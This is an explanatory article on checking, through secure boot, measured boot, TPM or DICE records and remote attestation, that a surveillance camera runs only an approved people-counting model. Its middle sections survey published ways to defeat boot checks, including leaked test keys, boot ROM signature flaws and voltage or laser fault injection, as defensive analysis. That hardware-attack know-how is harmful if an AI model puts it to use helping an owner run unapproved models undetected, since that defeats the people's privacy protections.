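# Verifying which AI model a surveillance camera is running: hardware attestation, roots of trust and their attacks

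## Cameras allowed to do only one thing, and why that is hard to check

A limited-purpose surveillance system is a camera or other sensor that may perform only one narrow task, such as counting the people entering a shop or raising an alarm when smoke appears. Its lens takes in as much detail as any other, but software in the device turns the picture into a number or an alert and discards the rest. In a modern camera that software usually includes a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from training examples, and the files that hold the network determine whether the camera counts heads or recognises faces. The limit therefore lasts only as long as the device runs the files that a regulator or other authority has allowed, here called the approved model. Outsiders can rely on the limit only if they can check which files the device is running. The main technical method available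 for this is hardware attestation, in which a chip inside the device produces signed evidence of the software that the device has loaded.

The case for limited-purpose devices starts from a trade-off between privacy and security. In a 2018 talk, the governance researcher Ben Garfinkel described a police officer facing a closed bag that may contain a bomb. The officer can open the bag and learn everything about the owner's belongings, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer searches only when the dog barks. If the dog never errs, the officer learns only whether the bag holds a bomb. Each false alarm exposes an innocent person's things, so privacy depends on the dog's accuracy. Garfinkel added that the dog helps with accountability, because the owner can see that the police used a dog instead of searching by hand, and bystanders can hear whether it barked.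 He thought software could do the dog's job by screening raw data that officials would otherwise look at themselves. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls devices of this kind "digital guard dogs" and would add a public right to inspect them at random.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because a camera's limits are easier to change than a dog's. No one can teach a dog overnight to read the letters in a bag. But only the files on a people-counting camera keep it from recognising faces, and whoever controls the camera can replace them without any outward sign to passers-by. Garfinkel argued that one advantage of automation is that an auditor can examine one piece of software instead of many human analysts. That advantage depends on every device in the field running the program the auditor examined.

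Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, gave the underlying idea a general form. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with the knowledge. They divide the problem into five parts, which fit a people counter closely:

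- Input privacy means that someone can process information, or have it processed, without exposing it. The owner of the camera receives a count and never handles the images.
- Output privacy means that the recipient cannot work backwards from the result to the people in the picture.
- Input verification lets the recipient check that the information comes from a trusted source, in this case a particular camera looking at a particular place.
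- Output verification lets the recipient check properties of the computation, for instance that the approved counting model produced the number.
- Flow governance settles who may alter the arrangement. For a camera this comes down largely to who may install new software.

Trask and colleagues use surveillance video to illustrate the bundling problem, in which someone who needs one fact, such as whether a suspect was in a certain place, also receives everything else in the frame. A people counter avoids this by releasing only the count. But checking the count can undermine privacy, because the obvious way to do it is to look at the images. The inspector then also needs oversight, a problem Trask and colleagues call recursive oversight. They argue that newer technical tools can let an auditor test a computation without seeing the data behind it. Camera attestation attempts this kind of output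 verification without revealing the images.

### What the software decides

The chip designer Arm markets processors for what it calls software-defined cameras, whose capabilities depend on the software they are running and no longer on the hardware they shipped with. *Faster Deployments with Software-defined Smart Cameras*, an Arm white paper by Beeraka, mentions a camera that sends out only a count of the people in view, and lists facial recognition among the ordinary uses of the same class of device. Manufacturers build these cameras with spare capacity and update them over the network, since sending a technician to each one would cost too much. Beeraka expects typical updates to be new and improved machine-learning models. Developers often package the software as containers, self-contained units that they can replace one at a time, so a new model need not disturb anything else on the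 device.

Much of the work of running a model is done by a neural accelerator, also called a neural processing unit, a part of the chip that performs a neural network's multiplications and additions far more efficiently than a general-purpose processor. According to Beeraka, camera applications range from under one billion operations a second to more than twenty trillion. In principle, an authority could therefore require a chip too weak for anything except counting. In practice, the market favors more powerful chips, because software-defined cameras are sold on their hardware's ability to take on tasks nobody had in mind at the time of purchase. A determined owner may also need only a slow face-recognition model that handles a few faces a minute, which a weak chip might still be able to run.

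### The BriefCam case

In one documented case in France, surveillance software was used beyond what was permitted. The software, BriefCam, condenses hours of recorded video and lets investigators filter it by features such as clothing, vehicle type and direction of movement. The French national police began acquiring it in 2015, and the gendarmerie, the country's second national police force, in 2017. In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that police were using it for face recognition. Two inquiries followed, one by three government inspectorates and one by the data protection authority, the CNIL.

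The inspectors Duthe, Girault and colleagues (2024) found in *Usage de logiciels d’analyse vidéo par les services de la police* that the publisher added face recognition in version 5.3, in November 2018, without particularly informing its users. Investigators could now load outside photographs, up to 500 according to the publisher, and compare them with the faces in a recording. The function was on by default, and only an administrator could switch it off. In most units, the administrator was also the user. The CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) reports that the gendarmerie's criminal intelligence service received the function in a 2022 update, which the interior ministry had not requested. The two dates are compatible, since the inspectors found that units updated their copies irregularly and that only 29 licences had the function.

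Written instructions did not prevent the function from being used. The head of the national police reminded his services of the ban in February 2023, but the gendarmerie issued no reminder. During urban riots that summer, investigators loaded photographs of suspects, some from the national criminal records file, into the software, which found several of these people in street footage. The investigators then ruled out the involvement of those it had found. Gendarmerie staff told the CNIL that the function was closer to a search for similar appearance than to true face recognition. The CNIL pointed to an internal document that suggested otherwise and held the use illegal.

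Duthe and colleagues counted at least 563 uses of BriefCam and one declared use of face recognition. The face recognition figure may well be right, but nobody can prove it. Duthe and colleagues were certain that the services had answered in good faith, but they conceded that they had no other evidence, because the program erased its audit log after 365 days and had never recorded which functions a user activated. The CNIL could not observe the software at the criminal intelligence service either, because the gendarmerie had removed it before CNIL staff visited in May 2024.

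The CNIL gave the ministry two months to prevent the use of face recognition in all its software of this type. It suggested locking the function under an administrator's account, with an automatic alert if anyone lifted the lock, or, preferably, using a version of the program without the function. The difference matters for verification because an administrator can undo a lock, which is a setting, while a version without face recognition is a different file that an outsider can tell apart from the old one. BriefCam's owner, Canon, had by then withdrawn the function from copies sold in France.

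The case has limits as a precedent. BriefCam ran on separate computers and analysed recordings. In its public summary, CNIL (2024) reported no real-time use of such analysis by the police or gendarmerie. The operator also did not scheme to add the function, which came in an ordinary update to a program the police had bought for other reasons.

### French law on algorithmic video

In France, separate rules govern software that automatically analyses live video. In 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics, Parliament allowed a trial in which algorithms could flag predetermined events in images from public cameras, but it excluded biometric data and face recognition. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled on a system in Nice that detected badly parked cars outside schools and alerted the police. According to Clubic's *Le Conseil d'État vient de tracer une ligne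 rouge* (2026), the judges held that a legal power to film the street does not include a power to have an algorithm analyse the footage, so Nice needed a further law to use the model with cameras it already had permission to run.

Parliament has since extended and widened the trial. It was due to end in March 2025, but a first extension carried it to the end of 2027. In May 2026 the Senate voted to continue it until 31 December 2030 and to include cameras inside buildings open to the public, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. The bill, known as RIPOST, became law that summer after the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a review by a digital rights group that opposes the measures, lists algorithmic video first among the new surveillance powers. The transport minister named the Gare du Nord in Paris and Marseille's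 Saint-Charles station as possible sites, according to *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (Başhoruz, 2026).

Operators may not keep to such rules. AFP's *L'Assemblée approuve les caméras algorithmiques dans les commerces contre le vol* (2026) quotes Paul Midy, the deputy behind a bill to allow algorithmic cameras in shops, as saying that 2,000 to 3,000 French shops already used them without authorisation. The number deserves some caution, because Midy wanted to legalise the practice and had no reason to make it look rare. This politician's estimate is the only public figure, perhaps because a camera running an unlawful model looks the same from the shop floor as a camera running none.

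### A station camera and the parties around it

Suppose a railway company mounts a camera above the entrance to a platform. An authority has approved it only to send out the number of people in view once a minute, which makes 1,440 numbers a day and no images. The company also wants to run face recognition, perhaps to follow fare dodgers from one station to the next, while the camera keeps sending plausible counts. Any model that exceeds the permission in this way is an unrestricted model.

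Five parties have a stake in this camera. The manufacturer builds it and puts secret keys into its chip. The operator, here the railway company, owns and runs it. The approving authority decides which code, weights and settings the camera may use. A verifier checks the evidence the camera sends, and may be the authority itself, a hired auditor or a passengers' association. The people filmed have the most at stake, but they did not choose the camera and usually cannot even send it a query.

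The operator is the main adversary, which is unusual for a customer. Beeraka's white paper covers outsiders, such as a hacker who takes over a traffic camera or gets at private video feeds, and it presents security certification as a way to reassure the end user. At the station, the end user is the party everyone else needs to check. The company can open the housing, work on the circuit board unobserved for months, cut the network connection at will, and buy identical cameras to practise on. A defence that is adequate against a remote intruder may do little against someone with the device on a workbench. Many operators will be honest, and BriefCam shows that a forbidden function can arrive without anyone planning it. But checks that hold against a dishonest owner also catch accidents, and not every check that catches accidents would hold against a dishonest owner.

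### Hashes, keys and weights

Evidence about a camera's software rests on a few cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, and finding a pair by random trial would take around 2^128 attempts. An authority can therefore publish the hash of an approved model file so that anyone with a model file can check whether it is the approved one, although the hash doesn't show what the model does.

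For a neural network, the most important file contains the model weights. These are the numbers, often millions of them, that are adjusted during training and that the network multiplies with the incoming image data. Two networks with identical code but different weights can do different jobs, so a hash of the code alone would miss the substitution that the railway company has in mind. The weights and settings need to be hashed too.

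A digital signature shows who vouched for a message. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that message. Forging a signature without the private key is infeasible. A valid signature proves that somebody used the private key, but the message may still be false. An operator who extracts the key from a camera can sign any message.

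Verifiers also need to know whose public key they have. They can find out from a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device. If the manufacturer certifies the key of every camera it sells, a verifier who trusts the manufacturer's own key can recognise all of those cameras.

A nonce is a fresh random number that the verifier sends with each request and that the device must include in what it signs. Without it, the railway company could record one accurate reply on the day of installation and replay it for years. The nonce shows that the device signed its reply after the request arrived, but it does not show what the device does a minute later.

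### Five questions in one

Checking whether the station camera is running the approved model means answering five separate questions, and an operator who wants to evade the check needs a usable gap in the answer to only one of them.

1. Is this the genuine device? The evidence might come from a computer that imitates the camera, or from an untouched camera in a cupboard while a different one hangs above the platform.
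2. Did it load the approved files? The operator may have exchanged the weights, or added a second model that starts alongside the first.
3. Did those files produce this output? A camera can load the counting model, leave it idle and send numbers that some other program made. The neural accelerator adds a complication, since evidence about the files that the main processor read does not automatically cover what the accelerator computed.
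4. Do the images go anywhere else? The approved model may run exactly as it should while a copy of the video travels to a server that recognises faces.
5. Can the approved model itself do more than it should? An authority may have approved a file that contains abilities it overlooked.

The BriefCam case shows that verifying which software a camera runs doesn't establish what that software can do or how the footage is later used. If an authority had approved the version on sale before November 2018 and compared hashes after each update, version 5.3 would have failed the comparison on the day a unit installed it. If the authority had instead approved version 5.3 based on a sales description, every comparison would have succeeded, even though the approved file included face recognition. Even flawless attestation evidence from every street camera in France would have revealed nothing about the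 search of summer 2023, because the investigators ran it afterwards on another machine, using footage that the cameras had recorded lawfully.

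## How a device controls and records the software it starts

The files the station camera runs depend on its boot chain, the sequence of steps that begins when the power comes on. A small program loads a larger one, which loads a larger one still, and the neural network's weights are loaded last. Each program can check the next one before starting it, record what it started, or do neither.

### From power-on to the weights

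The first code to run is the boot ROM, a small program that the chipmaker fixes in the silicon during production. The railway company cannot overwrite it, and the chipmaker cannot easily correct it. The chip also contains fuses, tiny elements that can change state only once. In the factory, the camera's manufacturer burns a hash of its public signing key into these fuses. Burning the hash instead of the key saves space, since a 3,072-bit key takes 384 bytes and its SHA-256 hash only 32.

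The boot ROM and the fuses are the camera's root of trust, which must be assumed to work correctly because nothing beneath it can check it. The boot ROM reads the next program, the boot loader, from a flash memory chip on the circuit board, together with a public key and a signature. It hashes the key, compares the result with the value stored in the fuses, and then uses the key to check the boot loader's signature. If both checks succeed, the boot loader starts, sets up the memory and loads the operating system, usually a form of Linux. The operating system then starts the inference program, which opens the weights and settings and runs the neural network.

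Commercial chips add more links. For the Jetson Orin, an Nvidia module for running neural networks outside data centres, wolfSSL's *Bare-Metal Secure Boot on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin with wolfBoot* lists the boot ROM, two Nvidia boot stages, a layer of Arm firmware and then a full UEFI environment, the kind of start-up software found in PCs. wolfSSL points out that the UEFI stage brings in drivers, file-system code and network code. It has an interest in saying so, since it offers a smaller replacement for that stage, but the point is sound because all of that code belongs to the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must be free of faults for a security claim to hold.

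According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the part of the chain that relies on keys in the Jetson's fuses ends at the boot loader. Everything after that, including the model's weights several steps later, needs its own checks.

### Refusing software and recording it

Secure boot allows only software with a valid signature to start. If the railway company alters the operating system, the signature no longer matches and the camera does not start it. In measured boot, each program computes a hash of the next program, called a measurement, and stores it before that program starts. This leaves a record of whatever ran, approved or not, but does not block any software.

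The difference matters because a signature shows only that the manufacturer released a piece of software. Suppose the manufacturer sells a people counter and a face-recognition camera built on the same chip, and signs the software of both with one key. The railway company could copy the face-recognition software onto the people counter, and secure boot would accept it. But the measurements would not match the reference values, which are the hashes that the approved software should produce. A camera that uses both secure boot and measurement keeps out software the manufacturer never signed and also shows which signed software it started.

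### How a TPM keeps the record

A record of this kind is useful only if programs that start later cannot rewrite it. Many computers keep it in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor specified by an industry body, the Trusted Computing Group. The TPM can be a separate chip or protected firmware inside the main one. It has registers that return to a fixed value, normally zero, when the device restarts. Until then, software can change these registers in only one way, by submitting a measurement, which the TPM combines with what is already there:

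new register value = SHA-256(old register value joined with the new measurement)

A simplified example with three-digit numbers shows the effect. Instead of using SHA-256, the device multiplies the old value by 37, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The approved weights have the measurement 346. The railway company replaces them with face-recognition weights, whose measurement is 902, and changes nothing else.

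| File measured | Measurement | Register with approved weights | Register with swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (restart) | none | 0 | 0 |
| Boot loader | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| Operating system | 530 | 448 | 448 |
| Inference program | 615 | 191 | 191 |
| Weights and settings | 346 or 902 | 413 | 969 |

The verifier expects 413 but receives 969. The device usually also keeps a log of the individual measurements, which the verifier can use to recompute the register's value and find the step where the two cameras begin to differ. If the company edits the log to show 346, the recomputed value no longer matches the register.

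With the toy rule, the company could bring the register from 969 back to 413 by submitting one more measurement, 560. With SHA-256, finding such a value would take around 2^256 attempts, which no one can carry out.

The company could instead try to alter the inference program so that it reports 346 whatever weights it opens. But the operating system measures the inference program before starting it, so the change would appear one line higher in the table. The same reasoning applies to each earlier link, back to the boot ROM, which nothing measures. If the chain stops at the inference program, as it does on a device that treats weights as ordinary data, both columns end at 191 and the table doesn't show that the weights were swapped.

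### How DICE keeps it in a key

A separate TPM adds cost, and many small devices lack one. The Trusted Computing Group also publishes a lighter scheme, DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), which needs only a secret number in the chip and a boot ROM that can hide it. The boot ROM reads the secret at power-on, uses it once and blocks access to it until the next restart. From there each layer of software receives a secret of its own, calculated as follows:

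next layer's secret = F(current secret, hash of the next layer)

Each layer computes the next layer's secret with F, passes it on and erases its own. Because F is a one-way function, a layer cannot calculate an earlier secret from its own.

In the station camera, the boot loader's secret depends on the chip's secret and the hash of the boot loader. The operating system's secret depends on the boot loader's secret and the hash of the operating system, and the secrets for the inference program and then the weights are derived the same way. If the company swaps only the weights, the first three secrets stay the same and the fourth changes completely. The camera derives its signing key from the fourth secret, so the key no longer matches the one certified for the approved model. The company cannot compute the right key outside the camera, because it knows the hash of the approved weights but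 not the inference program's secret.

DICE therefore depends heavily on secrecy. If the company extracts the chip's secret, it can compute the signing key for any software, since the hashes of approved software are usually public. A leak from a later layer does less harm, because that layer's secret changes when its code changes. An update therefore makes the leaked key useless, provided verifiers stop accepting it.

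### Why the model often falls outside the chain

Manufacturers designed boot chains to protect operating systems. An AI model arrives later, often over the network, in a file that the operating system treats much like any other data file.

In *AI'll Be Watching You*, Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) took apart several Wyze home security cameras that use a neural network to detect people. On one camera, the V3, they found a temporary folder of ten files for the company's on-device AI, which a program on the camera downloads from the manufacturer's server. When the researchers emptied the folder and ran the program again, it downloaded new copies. On devices like this, a temporary folder is usually stored in working memory and erased at every restart, so even a correct hash of the flash memory would not cover the files in it.

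An approval has to cover everything in the folder, which holds a start script, the inference program, supporting libraries and two settings files. The person-detection model is a block of data inside one of the libraries. The settings files list the kinds of object the model can report and the thresholds at which it reports them, so an owner could change what the camera reacts to without changing the weights. Tracey and colleagues list four commands in the start script, none of which checks a signature. One of them makes the inference program executable and another runs it.

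The flash memory of a second camera, the V3 Pro, held six further model files, whose names suggest faces, vehicles and number plates. The researchers found nothing on the camera that used them, and the camera worked normally after they deleted the files. A record of the files that the camera loads would omit these models, but they would still be available to anyone who managed to run them. An authority that approves a people counter could reasonably require that it contain no such files.

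### Signed packages, verified file systems and counters

The most direct remedy is a signed model package. The approving authority, or a manufacturer acting for it, bundles the weights, labels, thresholds and inference code with a list of their hashes and a version number, and signs the list. A loader on the camera checks the signature and the hashes before the accelerator receives any weights. The loader must belong to the verified chain, or the operator can remove the check. It must also check the same copy it will use, because an operator with access to the storage could otherwise swap the file after the check and before loading.

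Who holds the signing key matters as much as whether the camera checks the signature. If a customer such as the railway company can sign packages for its own cameras, as the market for software-defined cameras encourages, the signature on the model shows only that the company approved it.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Securing Edge AI through trusted computing* (2025) describes a demonstration with SecEdge, a security company. The device stores the AI application encrypted and locked to that device. A trusted program in a secure enclave, an isolated part of the processor, verifies the application, decrypts it and loads it into memory. This is an industry body's account of a member's product, and it reports no attempt to break the protection.

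A verified file system protects a whole storage area at once. The Linux version, dm-verity, divides the storage into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and arranges their hashes in a tree. An 8-megabyte model fills 2,048 blocks. Their hashes fit into 16 more blocks, and the hashes of those 16 fit into one. The hash of that last block is 32 bytes long and covers the whole model, and the boot chain can verify it together with the operating system. Whenever the camera reads part of the model, it recomputes the three hashes along one branch of the tree and refuses the data if any of them doesn't match. This catches changes made while the camera is running, which a single check at start-up would miss. dm-verity does not protect a model that the camera downloads later into an ordinary folder, as on the Wyze V3.

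Neither remedy protects against old software, because a package keeps its valid signature after someone discovers a fault in it. A rollback counter blocks old versions by storing the lowest version number the device will accept. Manufacturers often build the counter from fuses and burn one each time they want to rule out earlier versions. No one can turn the count back, and 32 fuses allow 32 increases. Balasubramaniam's *Cybersecurity Designed For the Edge* lists rollback prevention among the features of products from Ambarella, which makes chips for cameras. But the counter rises only when the device installs an update, so a railway company that prefers the faulty version can keep it by declining the update. A verifier has to notice that the camera is out of date.

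### Valid signatures on the wrong software

The easiest way to bypass secure boot is to obtain a signature that the device accepts. In July 2024 the security company Binarly disclosed one such case, which it named PKfail. American Megatrends, a supplier of PC firmware, had produced a test key for the top position in the UEFI key hierarchy and labelled it as not to be trusted. Several computer makers shipped products with that key, and someone had published its private half in a public code repository, behind a four-character password. Binarly found more than 200 affected models. An attacker still needed administrator rights or physical access to a machine, which an owner already has, but the attack then took very little effort. To fix the problem, each owner had to install a firmware update with a proper key.

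An attacker can also use old software with a genuine signature. BlackLotus, Windows malware that the security company ESET analysed in March 2023, included an outdated copy of Microsoft's boot program. Microsoft had fixed a flaw in that program in January 2022, but computers still accepted the flawed version. Criminals sold the malware for about $5,000, and installing it required administrator rights. Microsoft then blocked the old versions in stages over a long period, because blocking them all at once would have stopped many recovery disks from starting.

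Both cases concern PCs, but cameras would be vulnerable in the same way if their maker forgot a test key or a counter. The railway company could then sign an operating system that loads any weights, or go back to a release that did not check them. Measured boot would still help, because the forged or outdated software has a different hash, and the boot ROM and early stages that record it are intact. A verifier who compares the record with current reference values would see the change.

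### Approved software that lets other software in

Measurements help less when the approved files contain a vulnerability. In *CVE-2025-65817*, the researcher istaarkk describes the LSC Smart Connect, a store-brand camera whose start-up script looks for a file with a certain name on the memory card and runs it with full privileges, without checking it. The attack takes a memory card and a minute with the camera. If such a camera kept a measured-boot record of its built-in files, the record would still match the approved values, because the owner would not have changed any of those files.

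More expensive hardware has had similar flaws. ONEKEY's *Security Advisory Secure Boot Bypass on NVIDIA Jetson for Linux* reports that someone with physical access to a Jetson Xavier, Orin or Thor could bypass secure boot by inserting commands into an early stage of the Linux start-up. NIST's *CVE-2026-24154*, a March 2026 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, appears to describe the same flaw. Exploiting a separate flaw in the recovery mode of Jetson and IGX Orin devices also required physical access, and heise online's *AI platforms* reports that Nvidia has released updates for it.

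Such repairs do not always last. Tracey and colleagues gained full control of the Wyze V3 Pro through an error in how it handled the name of a wireless network. Wyze corrected the error in January 2024, but it reappeared in the V4, released that March, and Wyze had to correct it again. An owner who takes over a running camera this way can replace the model in memory without changing the start-up measurements. Software updates do repair such errors, so a verifier can refuse the affected versions.

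### Errors in the boot ROM

Errors in the boot ROM are more serious, because the manufacturer usually cannot update it. Several came to light in 2026 in chips that cameras use. The Chinese company Ingenic makes processors for inexpensive cameras, and its software runs the models in the Wyze cameras that Tracey and colleagues studied. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-50719* (2026), the boot ROM of Ingenic's T41 runs instructions from the boot loader's file before checking the file's signature, and those instructions can turn the check off. Tests on a T41 with secure boot enabled confirmed the flaw, and analysis of the T32, T40 and A1 boot ROMs showed closely related behaviour.

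The older Ingenic T31 does check the signature, but it compares only one of the eight 32-bit words in the SHA-256 hash. One word has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for an ordinary computer to search, while the full hash has 2^256. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50720* (2026) gives a success rate of about two in three for each forgery and reports that a retail Wyze Video Doorbell v2 accepted a forged image. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-50720* (2026) lists no fix.

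Both Ingenic attacks require writing to the camera's flash memory, which is not very difficult for an owner. Tracey and colleagues unsoldered the flash chips of two Wyze cameras and read them with a hobbyist's programmer, and tools of this type can also write to chips.

Chips from other makers have had comparable faults. Lutra Security's *CVE-2024-13942* (2026) explains that the boot ROM of the Rockchip RK3588S reads a signed header twice, and an attacker who controls the storage can exploit the gap between the check and the use. Espressif warned in June 2026 that the boot ROM of its ESP32-P4 and three other chips may accept an invalid signature when the manufacturer has chosen the ECDSA signature method. Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue in ESP32-H2* (2026) traces this to a missing check on the range of two numbers in the signature.

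On a chip with such a fault, secure boot and measured boot both fail. The railway company can start its own boot loader, which loads the face-recognition weights but sends the TPM the approved measurements (214, 530, 615 and 346 in the toy example), so the register ends at the expected 413. A remote verifier could not detect the forgery, but an inspector could find it by removing the flash chip and comparing its contents with the approved image.

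### Fault injection and the Tegra chips

Fault injection can defeat even a boot ROM that has no errors. An attacker briefly changes the running chip's voltage, clock or surroundings so that it skips or corrupts an instruction. If that instruction is the one that rejects a bad signature, the chip continues as though the signature were good. Most attempts do nothing or crash the chip, so attackers automate repeated attempts.

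Fault injection can reveal a flaw that attackers can then exploit without it, as happened with Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in Nintendo's Switch console. The X1 hides most of its boot ROM from other software. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes how several groups used voltage faults to stop the chip from hiding this code, then extracted it and searched it for mistakes. They found one that let unsigned software run. After that, owners could exploit the mistake with only a USB connection and published software. Nvidia could not correct the boot ROM in consoles already sold, so the mistake was fixed only in later hardware.

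Bittner and colleagues then tested the successor, the Tegra X2. Nvidia introduced this chip in 2016 for work such as machine learning, and Tesla and Mercedes used it in cars. The team attached a small switching circuit, controlled by an inexpensive development board, to the power supply of a module with its circuit board exposed. They found that the chip contains a hidden loader that Nvidia uses for testing. The loader accepts unsigned code, and only a check of the fuses blocks access to it. The first successful faults came after about eight hours of automatic attempts. Once the team knew the timing, they could open the loader in less than ten seconds, and usually in under two.

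This gave them control of the processor at the highest privilege level, which they used to read the boot ROM, the fuses and the registers that held secret keys. Bittner and colleagues point out that someone could build the circuit into a product permanently and repeat the fault at every start without a noticeable delay. A railway company could fit such an implant in each camera, although anyone who opened the housing might see it. If the camera's attestation key were stored in the fuses, the company would not need an implant, because it could extract the key and sign false reports on an ordinary computer.

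Nvidia confirmed the results and told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. For the X2, it suggested hard resin, metal shielding and changes to the circuit board that make the power supply harder to reach. Bittner and colleagues considered these measures useful up to a point, but an attacker interested in one device could move the chip to their own circuit board. A researcher named Katze later used fault injection to extract the X2's boot ROM from a Magic Leap One headset and found a flaw in its USB recovery mode, according to the trade publication Red Hot Cyber. If the report is right, the X2 can now be attacked through a USB port without laboratory equipment, as the X1 already could.

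Fault injection also works on some newer chips. BI.ZONE (2026), a Russian security company, used it to get past secure boot on the Rockchip RK3588, which manufacturers use in AI computing platforms, and to extract the chip's firmware encryption keys. In 2024 a team broke the secure boot of the ESP32 V3, a version that Espressif had hardened. *Hacking the Secure Boot of a hardened ESP32 SoC*, on The Mail Archive, reports a rate of 3.4 attempts a second, or about 294,000 a day. At that rate, a fault that works once in 100,000 tries would succeed roughly three times a day. But a team that tried to attack Qualcomm's Snapdragon 845 with secure boot enabled did not succeed, according to *Fault injection attacks on the Snapdragon 845* in the newsletter it4sec. Failed attacks probably get less publicity than successful ones, so the published record may make chips look weaker than they are on average.

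### What the countermeasures achieve

Designers can try to detect a disturbance or to make the software tolerate one. Detectors measure the supply voltage and reset the chip when the voltage changes too much. Software can check every important condition twice, represent "yes" and "no" with numbers that differ in many bits, add random delays so that an attacker cannot time the fault, and count its steps to detect a skipped one. Bittner and colleagues found most of these software measures in leaked code for a revised Tegra X1, but not in the X2.

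The best public test of such defences involved the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller that costs about a dollar. It has secure boot, glitch detectors and a redundancy coprocessor, which performs the extra checks and delays. In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret from the chip's fuse memory. Nobody succeeded within the month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reported four successful entries and a fifth attack by Hextree, a security firm it had hired. All five required physical access to the chip.

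The attacks got around the chip's defences in different ways. Aedan Cullen interrupted the power to the fuse memory, which then returned a fixed test value instead of the real settings. The chip started with its debugging port open, regardless of the settings the manufacturer had burned into the fuses. After several months of work, Marius Muench used a voltage fault to make the chip restart into unsigned code. According to *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the detectors missed this fault because Raspberry Pi had tuned them for the chip's normal clock speed of 150 megahertz, and the USB boot loader runs on a slower clock. Kévin Courdesses built a laser system on a limited budget and used it to make the chip check a genuine piece of software but run a different one.

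Hextree found that the detectors, at their most sensitive setting, caught many voltage faults but missed enough to leave an attack feasible with some effort. Electromagnetic pulses from a small coil affected only part of the chip and did not disturb the detectors. In *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures Part 1*, IOActive doubts that the chip's four detectors can cover faults in a small area. Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated its detectors, the difficulty of injecting several faults in a row, and the cost of a laser attack.

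Raspberry Pi corrected most of the weaknesses in a new revision of the chip, A4, which it announced in July 2025 in *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. It stopped making the original revision and withdrew its remaining stock. By then it had sold more than half a million boards in the Pico 2 range, which carries the chip, and an update cannot turn an older chip into an A4. A verifier relying on the fixes therefore needs to know which revision a camera contains.

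In a second contest, entrants had to use the chip's power consumption or similar signals to recover the key that decrypts its firmware. No one had won after almost six months, and Raspberry Pi made the task easier by removing one of the defences (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026). The lack of a winner in that time is mildly encouraging, although the first contest also went a month without one.

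Revision A4 does not fix one weakness from the first contest. The security company IOActive read the fuse memory directly with a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument for inspecting chips. So far it has been able to recover only the combined value of each pair of neighbouring bits, and Raspberry Pi recommends storing secrets in a form that this does not reveal. The process destroys the chip's packaging, and Raspberry Pi describes it as painstaking and expensive. A railway company might pay for it once if all its cameras shared one secret, but if every camera has its own, the company would have to pay again for each camera it wanted to imitate.

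## How a device reports its software to someone else

Measured boot stores its record inside the station camera, where the railway company controls access to it. In remote attestation, the chip signs this record with its attestation key, a private key it holds for this purpose, and the camera sends the signed record to a distant verifier. The signature lets the verifier detect any edits by the company.

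### From the nonce to the verdict

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in general terms. It was published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. It divides the work into roles and leaves the choice of processor and message format open, so it applies to a camera as well as a server.

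The verifier first sends the camera a nonce. The camera gathers its measurements, adds the nonce and signs everything with its attestation key. The IETF calls the signed result evidence. The manufacturer supplies an endorsement, typically a certificate stating that the private half of that key exists only inside a genuine camera. The approving authority, or someone it appoints, supplies the reference values. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values, applies its policy and signs a verdict, called an attestation result. An official deciding whether the camera may stay in place then needs to trust only the verifier, and does not have to know every manufacturer's keys and formats.

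The verdict can reach that official in two ways. In the passport model, the camera collects the verdict and shows it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the official forwards the camera's evidence to the verifier and waits for an answer. The passport model saves the verifier work, but it lets the railway company keep showing a favourable verdict until it expires. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a common format for verdicts, was still a working-group draft in May 2026.

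Birkholz and colleagues describe a use of remote attestation that is close to the camera's situation. A manufacturer sells devices that contain a valuable machine-learning model and fears that customers will copy it, so its server releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after the device passes attestation. Here too the customer is the potential attacker, but the check protects the manufacturer's property rather than the people a camera records.

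### A report from the station camera

With the three-digit toy measurements used above for the TPM, a simplified report might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Nonce | 58213 |
| Camera identifier | 0417 |
| State of the chip | secured, debugging port closed |
| Software versions | system 5.2, model package 12 |
| Measurement log | 214, 530, 615, 346 |
| Register | 413 |
| Signature | made with the attestation key of camera 0417 |
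| Certificate | the manufacturer's statement that this key belongs to camera 0417 |

A careful verifier would work through it in roughly this order:

1. Check that the certificate leads back to the manufacturer and that nobody has revoked it. Without a valid certificate, the reply could come from a computer imitating a camera. A revoked one suggests that the key has leaked, in which case its signatures no longer count as evidence.
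2. Check that this is the key registered for this site. If it isn't, a different camera has answered. An endorsement alone would not catch this, because it covers every camera the manufacturer makes. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a business that wants only its own laptops on its network, and not every healthy laptop of the same make.
3. Check the signature. A failure means that someone changed the report after the camera signed it, or never had the key.
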